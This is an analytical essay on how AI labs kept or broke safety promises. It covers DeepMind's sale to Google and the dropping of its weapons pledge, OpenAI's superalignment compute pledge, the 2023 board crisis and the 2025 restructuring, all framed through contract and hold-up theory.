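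Hassabis has since said that he stopped believing in formal protections, according to *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of him quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He had first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work even if the two sides did not trust each other. He came to doubt that any board would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and to think that people who draw red lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. He decided to build trust inside Google instead, so that he would be involved when a safety question came up.

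In contract theory terms, Hassabis gave up on a commitment device and settled for a relational contract. His point about red lines is also the standard explanation of why contracts are incomplete. Turner objects that Hassabis reached this view only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had refused the alternative, and that someone involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with shares and friendships at stake. The order of events favours Turner, but people often change their minds after trying something that fails, and Hassabis may have learned from the negotiations.

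Hassabis has not given up on outside control. In July 2026 he called for a standards body for frontier AI within the American government, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. It would be modeled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could also bind Google's competitors, which no agreement between DeepMind and Google could have done.

### The merger and the end of the weapons pledge

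In April 2023, under pressure from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, run by Hassabis. The merger ended any realistic prospect of independence but gave him authority over far more of Google's AI work. It probably also made the 2014 promise on military use harder to apply, because once people from both laboratories were building the Gemini models together, nobody could easily say which technology had come "out of DeepMind".

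DeepMind and Google also made public promises in 2018. DeepMind, its founders and several senior Google researchers signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google published AI principles the same year, after employees protested against a military contract. It said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It did not renew the military contract and withdrew its bid for another, worth $10 billion.

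On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He told Axios (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of any project would have to substantially outweigh the risks. In the TIME interview he said that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. Google (2026) says in its annual report on responsible AI that it revised the principles to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. Turner replies that because a promise to weigh benefits against harms rules nothing out in advance, nobody can break it.

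The change had practical consequences in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. In late April, news outlets reported that Google had signed a classified agreement. The agreement states that the military should not use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust safety settings when the government asks. Turner considers the restrictions on military use unenforceable, and the rest of the agreement seems to support his view.

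Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg News show that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. A review like this can work when Google knows what a project is for, but it may never find that out under an agreement covering any lawful purpose.

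### Scarce skills and ownership

Hassabis's team kept considerable leverage after the sale. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather pay for their work than see them leave for Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also produced favourable publicity, such as AlphaGo's victory over a champion Go player in 2016, though it had to keep producing more. This helps explain why Google covered years of heavy losses and let the founders stay in London and run their own research.

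Google could take back the freedom it had given DeepMind's founders. A separate legal structure would have lasted even after the founders became less useful, but Google refused to grant one. Their skills seem to explain how much freedom they had, but it never became a right because Google owned DeepMind. Compute strengthened Google's position further, because Hassabis wanted to build AGI and only a few companies could afford the machines. If he had left, he would have lost his laboratory and had to ask one of those companies for another.

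Google also made it more expensive for the founders to leave. A source close to the company said its parent, Alphabet, had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hodson put the value of Hassabis's shares at about £100 million. The delay suggests that Alphabet still badly wanted to keep them.

A strict hold-up reading fits the military promise less well. If the sale had removed Google's only reason to keep its word, Google would probably have broken the promise quickly, but the principles stayed in place until 2025. By then the rewards for military work and the risks of refusing it had both grown. Google would have faced the same pressure from the Pentagon even if it had never promised DeepMind anything. The sunk contribution matters mainly because it left the founders with little to threaten Google with. They could no longer refuse to sell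 the company, and as far as outsiders know, none of them offered to resign.

The founders also had far more bargaining power than employed safety staff, and few researchers ever have as much. They could refuse to sell a whole company, they had expensive lawyers and a year to negotiate, and the sale made them rich. Even so, Google's promises about its later conduct proved much less reliable than the money.

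### What employees could do

Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but that Pichai might listen to a few people who were very hard to replace, so he sought help from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment of it.

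These efforts may have had some effect. Dean and 18 Google DeepMind employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The *New York Times* then reported that the brief had added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of military work, as it had in 2018. More than 600 employees later signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google signed an agreement to do it anyway.

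Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because the agreement contains no binding limits. This is a guess, since Dean could have made the threat and failed. He clearly had an alternative to staying, since in August 2026 he left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop, a company in which Google is investing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner had planned around one person because a larger group is easier to split. If several senior people threatened to leave together, he reasoned, Google could offer each of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and those who refused would no longer know whether anyone else still planned to leave.

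Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in the same month to become chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, saying he wanted time for the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Pichai. One engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and several prominent scientists had recently left for Anthropic. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Some insiders told Axios that low morale was one reason Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. If they are right, Google still depends on its staff's goodwill, which its contracts don't guarantee.

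Other employees have resigned over military work. In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the departure of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Those who stayed have sought union recognition through legal channels. On 12 November, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to trigger a ballot covering about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said management had treated earlier talks as box-ticking. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides.

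Google would have to respect the result of a ballot, so the staff could gain an outside enforcer, which the founders may never have had. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. But when the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The union would need Google's agreement to bargain over anything else, and its best way to get that would be to threaten a strike.

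## OpenAI's alignment team and the promise of 20 per cent of compute

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who set their conditions before selling their company, OpenAI's alignment team received its best-known promise after it had delivered its most valuable work. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It had released ChatGPT seven months earlier, after training it with a method that came out of safety research.

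### Training on human preferences

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, gets a score for each and gradually learns to do whatever scores well. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, which is easy for most video games but very hard for a task like cleaning a table, and a badly written rule can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the rule with people's judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three of the six researchers worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and they connected the difficulty of writing a good rule to a wider worry that AI systems would pursue goals their makers did not share.

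They showed a person two video clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving every clip a score, *r*. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>)

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is about 73 per cent. If the person picks B, training moves the two scores closer together. Meanwhile the program learns to raise its predicted score, and its new attempts provide new clips to compare. With about an hour of human judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be difficult to describe in a formula.

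*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text and that often ignored what users asked for. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

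OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 got a prompt with examples to steer it. This tuning took less than 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Later in 2022 the company used much the same method to make ChatGPT.

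### Safety work that customers wanted

The alignment team ran the InstructGPT project, and some of the gains were clearly about safety. On one test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required it to use only a supplied text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and when asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues also saw the method as a building block for aligning far more capable systems.

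But it was also product work that a manager with no interest in AI risk would have wanted. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers had contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

Its value to OpenAI is less certain. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, played down its commercial importance in early 2023, writing that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. If he was right, OpenAI could have made a decent chatbot without its alignment team.

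By the time InstructGPT came out, Christiano had left OpenAI, as had his two OpenAI co-authors on the 2017 paper, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had helped to found a rival lab, Anthropic. OpenAI went on using the method without them, so their contribution was sunk. However, the investment was not specific to OpenAI, because the researchers had published the method and any lab could hire them to do the work again. They could no longer withhold the method, but their outside options were probably better than before.

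### What the pledge left open

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI conceded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would not be enough, because people cannot reliably judge the work of such systems. It promised that, over those four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" would go to the problem.

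Leike was delighted, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He left out the pledge's qualifier, "secured to date", as did many other people.

Outsiders could not easily check the commitment, because OpenAI did not publish the total of which the 20 per cent was a share. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or also capacity that OpenAI had ordered for later years. The announcement contained no schedule and named nobody who would decide whether the company was on track. It was also inconsistent about who would get the compute. The opening paragraph tied the 20 per cent to the new team's effort, while a later one called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said that many teams would contribute.

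*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never learned how the company would calculate the team's share. One source said the promise might have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

These differences become very large as a company grows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and its total doubled every year. The table compares a fifth of each year's total with a fifth of the July 2023 total.

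| Year of the pledge | Total capacity | A fifth of the current total | A fifth of the July 2023 total | The fixed amount as a share of current capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Second | 200 | 40 | 20 | 10% |
| Third | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| Fourth | 800 | 160 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All four | 1,500 | 300 | 80 | 5.3% |

Under both readings, the team gets 20 units in the first year, so nobody would notice the difference until the second. Over four years, a 20 per cent share of each year's capacity comes to almost four times the fixed amount. If capacity tripled every year instead, the fixed amount would be only 2 per cent of total capacity over the four years.

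OpenAI could provide even less and still meet the wording of the pledge. At 5 per cent of the July 2023 capacity a year, the team would get a total of 20 units, a fifteenth of what it would get from a fifth of the current total. OpenAI could also provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Nobody could then show a breach before July 2027, when the four years end. The pledge would not have helped a researcher who needed the compute in 2024, even though OpenAI had not technically broken it.

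### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the team's budget never came close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 total and that managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In a report summarised by OODA Loop, a member of the team also said that managers often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

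The team still produced some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike ended his posts by urging OpenAI's employees to change its culture themselves (Goldman, 2024), and he did not ask them to leave with him.

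Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They stressed rigorous testing and learning from the models the company was building. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the compute.

In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five American senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge and what steps it was taking to do so. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company still stood by the pledge, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources" and again leaving out the words "secured to date".

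Kwon had a point, since the original announcement mentioned many teams. But OpenAI had also described the new effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Counting all safety work towards the 20 per cent would make the pledge much easier to keep. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Such monitoring may be an excellent use of compute, but it is different from research on an unsolved problem.

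Nobody outside the company's leadership was in a good position to enforce the promise. The researchers had a website announcement rather than a contract, and the senators could ask questions but had no obvious way to make OpenAI provide the compute. Sutskever had sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, but he lost his seat after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

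### What OpenAI was paying for

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of compute must have been made in return for something it still wanted, rather than for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it already had. American and English courts do not normally enforce a promise made in return for work already done, and economists would not call it hold-up if such a promise were broken.

Recruitment is the most obvious possible reason for the promise. Much of the announcement reads like a job advertisement, and it was aimed at machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Such people can get a high salary almost anywhere, so compute is a good thing to offer them. OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing its existing alignment researchers, since some of their former colleagues were now at Anthropic. Leike said at the time that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one.

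The pledge also helped OpenAI's reputation. Altman had testified to the Senate about the dangers of AI in May 2023, and later in July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI and other labs. A large, specific number was immediately useful in discussions with government, whereas the compute was due over four years.

The failure therefore looks more like a default on an unsecured loan than like hold-up in the strict sense. People joined the team, stayed on it, or told their friends that OpenAI was serious, and they could not take back that time or endorsement. They probably had only a modest amount at stake, since the team lasted ten months and most of its members could have found other good jobs.

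Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and led a team there on much the same problems, while Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Leike's case resembles the version of the worked model in which a rival lab bids for the team. He could still get a good job, but he lost his claim on OpenAI's compute when he left.

OpenAI still needed something from the team, which is harder for the theory to explain. By its own account, it had no way to control superintelligence, and it had asked these researchers to find one within four years. The theory implies that a lab should treat researchers well while it is waiting for valuable work from them. Perhaps managers did not expect to need the method soon, or thought other employees could develop it. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on testing current models suggests that they may instead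 have come to think the team was working on the wrong thing.

The timing of the refusals would help distinguish between these explanations, but Kahn's sources disagreed about it. Five of them said that access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, in which Sutskever had taken part. They also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments about compute, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. On their account, the pledge depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues and weakened when he lost it. Another source said the problems had been there from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have planned to deliver much in the first year. In neither account did the refusals follow the delivery of a particular piece of work.

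Competition for chips could also explain a good deal. ChatGPT was growing quickly, and every lab was short of processors in 2023 and 2024. It would be most useful to know how often OpenAI refused flex requests from its other research teams. If it turned down every team, the alignment team was refused because compute was scarce. But a pledge of a fixed share should have protected the team from scarcity, since a team hardly needs a guarantee when compute is plentiful.

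The sources for all this were anonymous, and most sympathised with the team, but they agreed closely about the low budgets, and OpenAI has never published figures to contradict them. It seems very likely that the team got much less compute than it had reasonably expected. It is still impossible to say whether OpenAI broke its literal promise, because of how the company worded it.

### Later departures and disbanded teams

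Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on AGI safety had left. The count came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders. He described people giving up individually, whereas the Fisher brothers had acted together to get their shares out of General Motors. Because the researchers left one at a time, OpenAI had time to replace or reassign people after each departure.

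John Schulman, who left that August, gives some evidence for the other side. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had taken over alignment research after Leike resigned. He moved to Anthropic after three months, but wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. People tend to be polite when they leave on good terms, but Schulman was well placed to know how much support alignment research had.

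OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. He said the constraints on what he could publish had become too much, although he thought some limits were reasonable for a company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* covers 2026 testimony about the team's end, given in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

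In February 2026 the company also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who had explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public since September 2024. It gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. The team had little to do with technical safety, so its end is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats researchers.

Disbanding a team removes the person whose job was to ask for its share of the budget, even if its members carry on the work under another manager, as they often do. The same month, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, its work on dangerous capabilities, and Altman said he would sleep better as a result. Two years after Leike left OpenAI, some safety specialists could evidently still get a good offer, even from OpenAI.

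### Measuring a lab's spending on safety

No lab seems to have matched OpenAI's 2023 pledge with a share that outsiders can check, but Anthropic has at least published a measurement. It estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers a single week and is not a promise, and the percentage would be smaller if the total included the compute that serves customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing such figures and says it plans to let independent evaluators inside to monitor them. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, its researchers could have pointed to a shortfall within a few months.

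A lab may lose less than its managers fear by promising safety research a share of compute in advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides compute among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Among the rules Gan tests that keep safety's share constant, the lab loses little by committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Timing also matters, because what researchers learn early reduces the danger from every later model. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. These reductions are only illustrative because the starting risks are assumed, but they are a reason to be wary of any pledge that a lab could keep by withholding the compute until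 the fourth year.

Gan finds an exception when safety work also makes models more capable, because fixing the share in advance then has greater drawbacks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made OpenAI's models much more useful. A lab that expects another method like it has an honest reason to want to adjust its safety budget later, but its researchers cannot easily tell that reason from an excuse.

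## OpenAI's charter, its nonprofit board and the staff revolt of 2023

The compute pledge was only an announcement, but OpenAI's staff also seemed to have a protection that few companies offer. A nonprofit board legally controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to a mission instead of to investors. In November 2023 the board used its most important power and dismissed the chief executive, but within five days the employees had forced it to take him back.

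### What the Charter and the profit cap promised

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and published its Charter in April 2018, when it had donors but no shareholders. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the Charter's best-known line, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, but humanity cannot sue, so the line gave nobody a legal claim.

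The Charter's most specific promise was that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to be settled case by case. It also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival's values were good enough. Researchers who hoped to publish freely got less from the document, since OpenAI said it expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

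In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost money as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

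The nonprofit's board therefore held the residual control rights. It could replace the chief executive and would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence to the company's technology did not cover. Nobody below the board could enforce much. State attorneys general can sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, but employees generally cannot. Some employees had still relied on that purpose. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that twelve of them later accused OpenAI in a court brief of betraying the mission that had attracted them.

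### Five days in November

The board had six members in November 2023: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday the 17th, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day.

On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, and later counts were close to 740. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

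Altman's return was agreed late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

Many signatories had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he came back.

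The board's legal power was never really in dispute, but its fallback was terrible. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI at 100 with a new chief executive and its staff intact, at 60 with Altman back, and at 10 if the staff left for Microsoft. If they put the chance of a walkout at *p*, holding firm was worth

100(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 100 − 90*p*

which is better than 60 only if *p* is below about 44 per cent. The directors did not have to believe that everyone would go. A roughly even chance was enough to make giving in the better choice.

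Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff hurt the board in two ways. It made a walkout more likely, because nobody who left risked unemployment. It also made a walkout worse by the board's own standards, because much the same people could have built much the same systems at Microsoft without a nonprofit in charge. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position makes some sense if the staff would have scattered and AI development would have slowed. If the directors valued that outcome at 50, they should have held firm unless they thought a walkout was more than 80 per cent likely.

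The 2019 agreements didn't help, because they could make employees accept a financial loss for the sake of the Charter but couldn't make them stay.

### Whose threat to leave was credible

Altman and Brockman had the most credible threat because they had already left and had a new employer. Microsoft's position was nearly as strong. It supplied OpenAI's compute, had reportedly paid only part of the roughly $13 billion it had promised, and could keep using the technology it had licensed.

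The ordinary employees' threat is harder to judge because they never had to carry it out. Some later told reporters that they had not wanted to work at Microsoft. But signing got safer as more people signed. Those who stayed at a company of 770 would still own valuable shares if 50 people left, but not if 700 did. OpenAI's staff overcame the difficulty Klein saw in a whole team threatening to leave, because one employer had offered to take all of them and they all wanted the same thing.

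Safety staff acting alone would have had much less effect. The 25 or so people on the superintelligence team at its end would have made up about 3 per cent of the workforce in November 2023, and ChatGPT would have kept running without them. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI had also shown that it could keep growing after a large group of safety-minded researchers left to found Anthropic.

The safety researchers' demands were also harder to meet. The employees who revolted wanted the board to do one thing, and everyone could see when it was done. A safety team that wants compute for four years, or a say over every release, has to be able to threaten to quit each time a manager falls short. A researcher who thinks OpenAI is dangerous may also believe that her leaving would make it more dangerous.

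The safety staff did not bargain separately. Leike publicly called on the board to resign, even though its directors had the best legal position to protect his team. The directors had few allies because they had given employees almost no explanation.

One could describe this as a hold-up of the nonprofit. Its donors' money and early research were sunk, and the people it depended on used that dependence to change who controlled it. A former employee who signed the letter later said that people had millions of dollars at stake, and that many did not trust Altman but thought the alternative was the death of the company. OpenAI's lawyers have rejected the claim that the revolt was about money.

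There is fairly good evidence that this was not simply a case of profit defeating safety. A law firm hired by the new board reported in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion in firing Altman, and that they did so because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Toner has said that the loss of trust was partly about safety, because Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The employees may also have sincerely thought that directors who could not explain the firing should not be running the company.

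### The restructuring of 2025

Investors next sought to change OpenAI's structure. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* describes the capped-profit form as arcane and says it seemed to make investors nervous. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The Japanese investor SoftBank then agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, but OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to get all of it. SoftBank could hold back money until it got the structure it wanted, and safety staff had no similar leverage.

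Former staff did have allies. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware, and Goldman notes that it needed approval from both. OpenAI replied that its plans would strengthen the nonprofit.

In May it changed course. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter that the nonprofit would remain in control and the company would become a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must consider a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' interests, but The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* points out that the directors decide how to weigh the two. The open letter may have contributed to the change, though Bonta's office had been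 investigating for about a year by then.

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after getting concessions from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter, counted 20 in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The main terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

| | Capped-profit structure | After October 2025 |
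|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit governs it directly | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them |
| Mission against profit | The mission comes first in everything | Only the mission counts on safety and security, and directors balance interests elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Whatever exceeds the caps | About 26 per cent of the company |
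| Power to stop a release | Part of the board's general authority | A named committee of the nonprofit |
| Outside enforcement | Charity law | Charity law and written terms with two states |

Losing the cap matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and employees could together have received $1 trillion before reaching their caps. If the company eventually had $500 billion to distribute, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old arrangement and $130 billion from its 26 per cent stake under the new one. If it had $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the old arrangement and $2.6 trillion under the new one. The nonprofit would get the same amount under both if the company had about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit has therefore given up much of what it would have received in the outcome the Charter was written for, in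 which one company builds AGI and earns more than any company before it.

In exchange, the nonprofit immediately became very rich. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its stake at $130 billion. By the end of that year the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about $140 billion in shares and rights to more shares worth another $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those rights could make the comparison above somewhat less unfavourable. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

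Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the deal's concessions ensured safety would come first. Not For Private Gain still considered the outcome contrary to the charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. Critics also noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement, a change described in Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). The change may have little legal effect, since the agreement with California refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and keeps that wording.

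The attorneys general faced a problem similar to the safety staff's. They had the most leverage while OpenAI needed their approval to collect SoftBank's money, and they lost much of that leverage once they approved. They protected themselves better than most employees could. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares. The notice gives Bonta time to go to court but not a veto. Employees are not parties to the agreement, so they can complain to him but probably can't enforce it.

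### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike resigned, with Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

On paper the committee is powerful. It oversees safety and security in the development and release of models, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to give it an effective right of approval. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the release would be allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all of its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

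The best evidence that these powers are real is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. No safety team in the earlier cases had a comparable record of delaying its employer's products.

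The public can't easily judge how much OpenAI gave up by complying with the two requests, because it doesn't know which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what the committee had found. A lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, that the delays were short, or that the committee asked only when managers already half agreed.

The committee has formal authority, but how much it has in practice depends on what it can find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

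This is surprising because the nonprofit could apparently get such staff from the company. The California agreement requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people, technology and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee lacks its own evaluators, the most likely reason is that the board has not insisted on them.

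The overlap between the boards may help explain why. Until September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, adds that Altman has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, controls a large drug company and has a fully independent board, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

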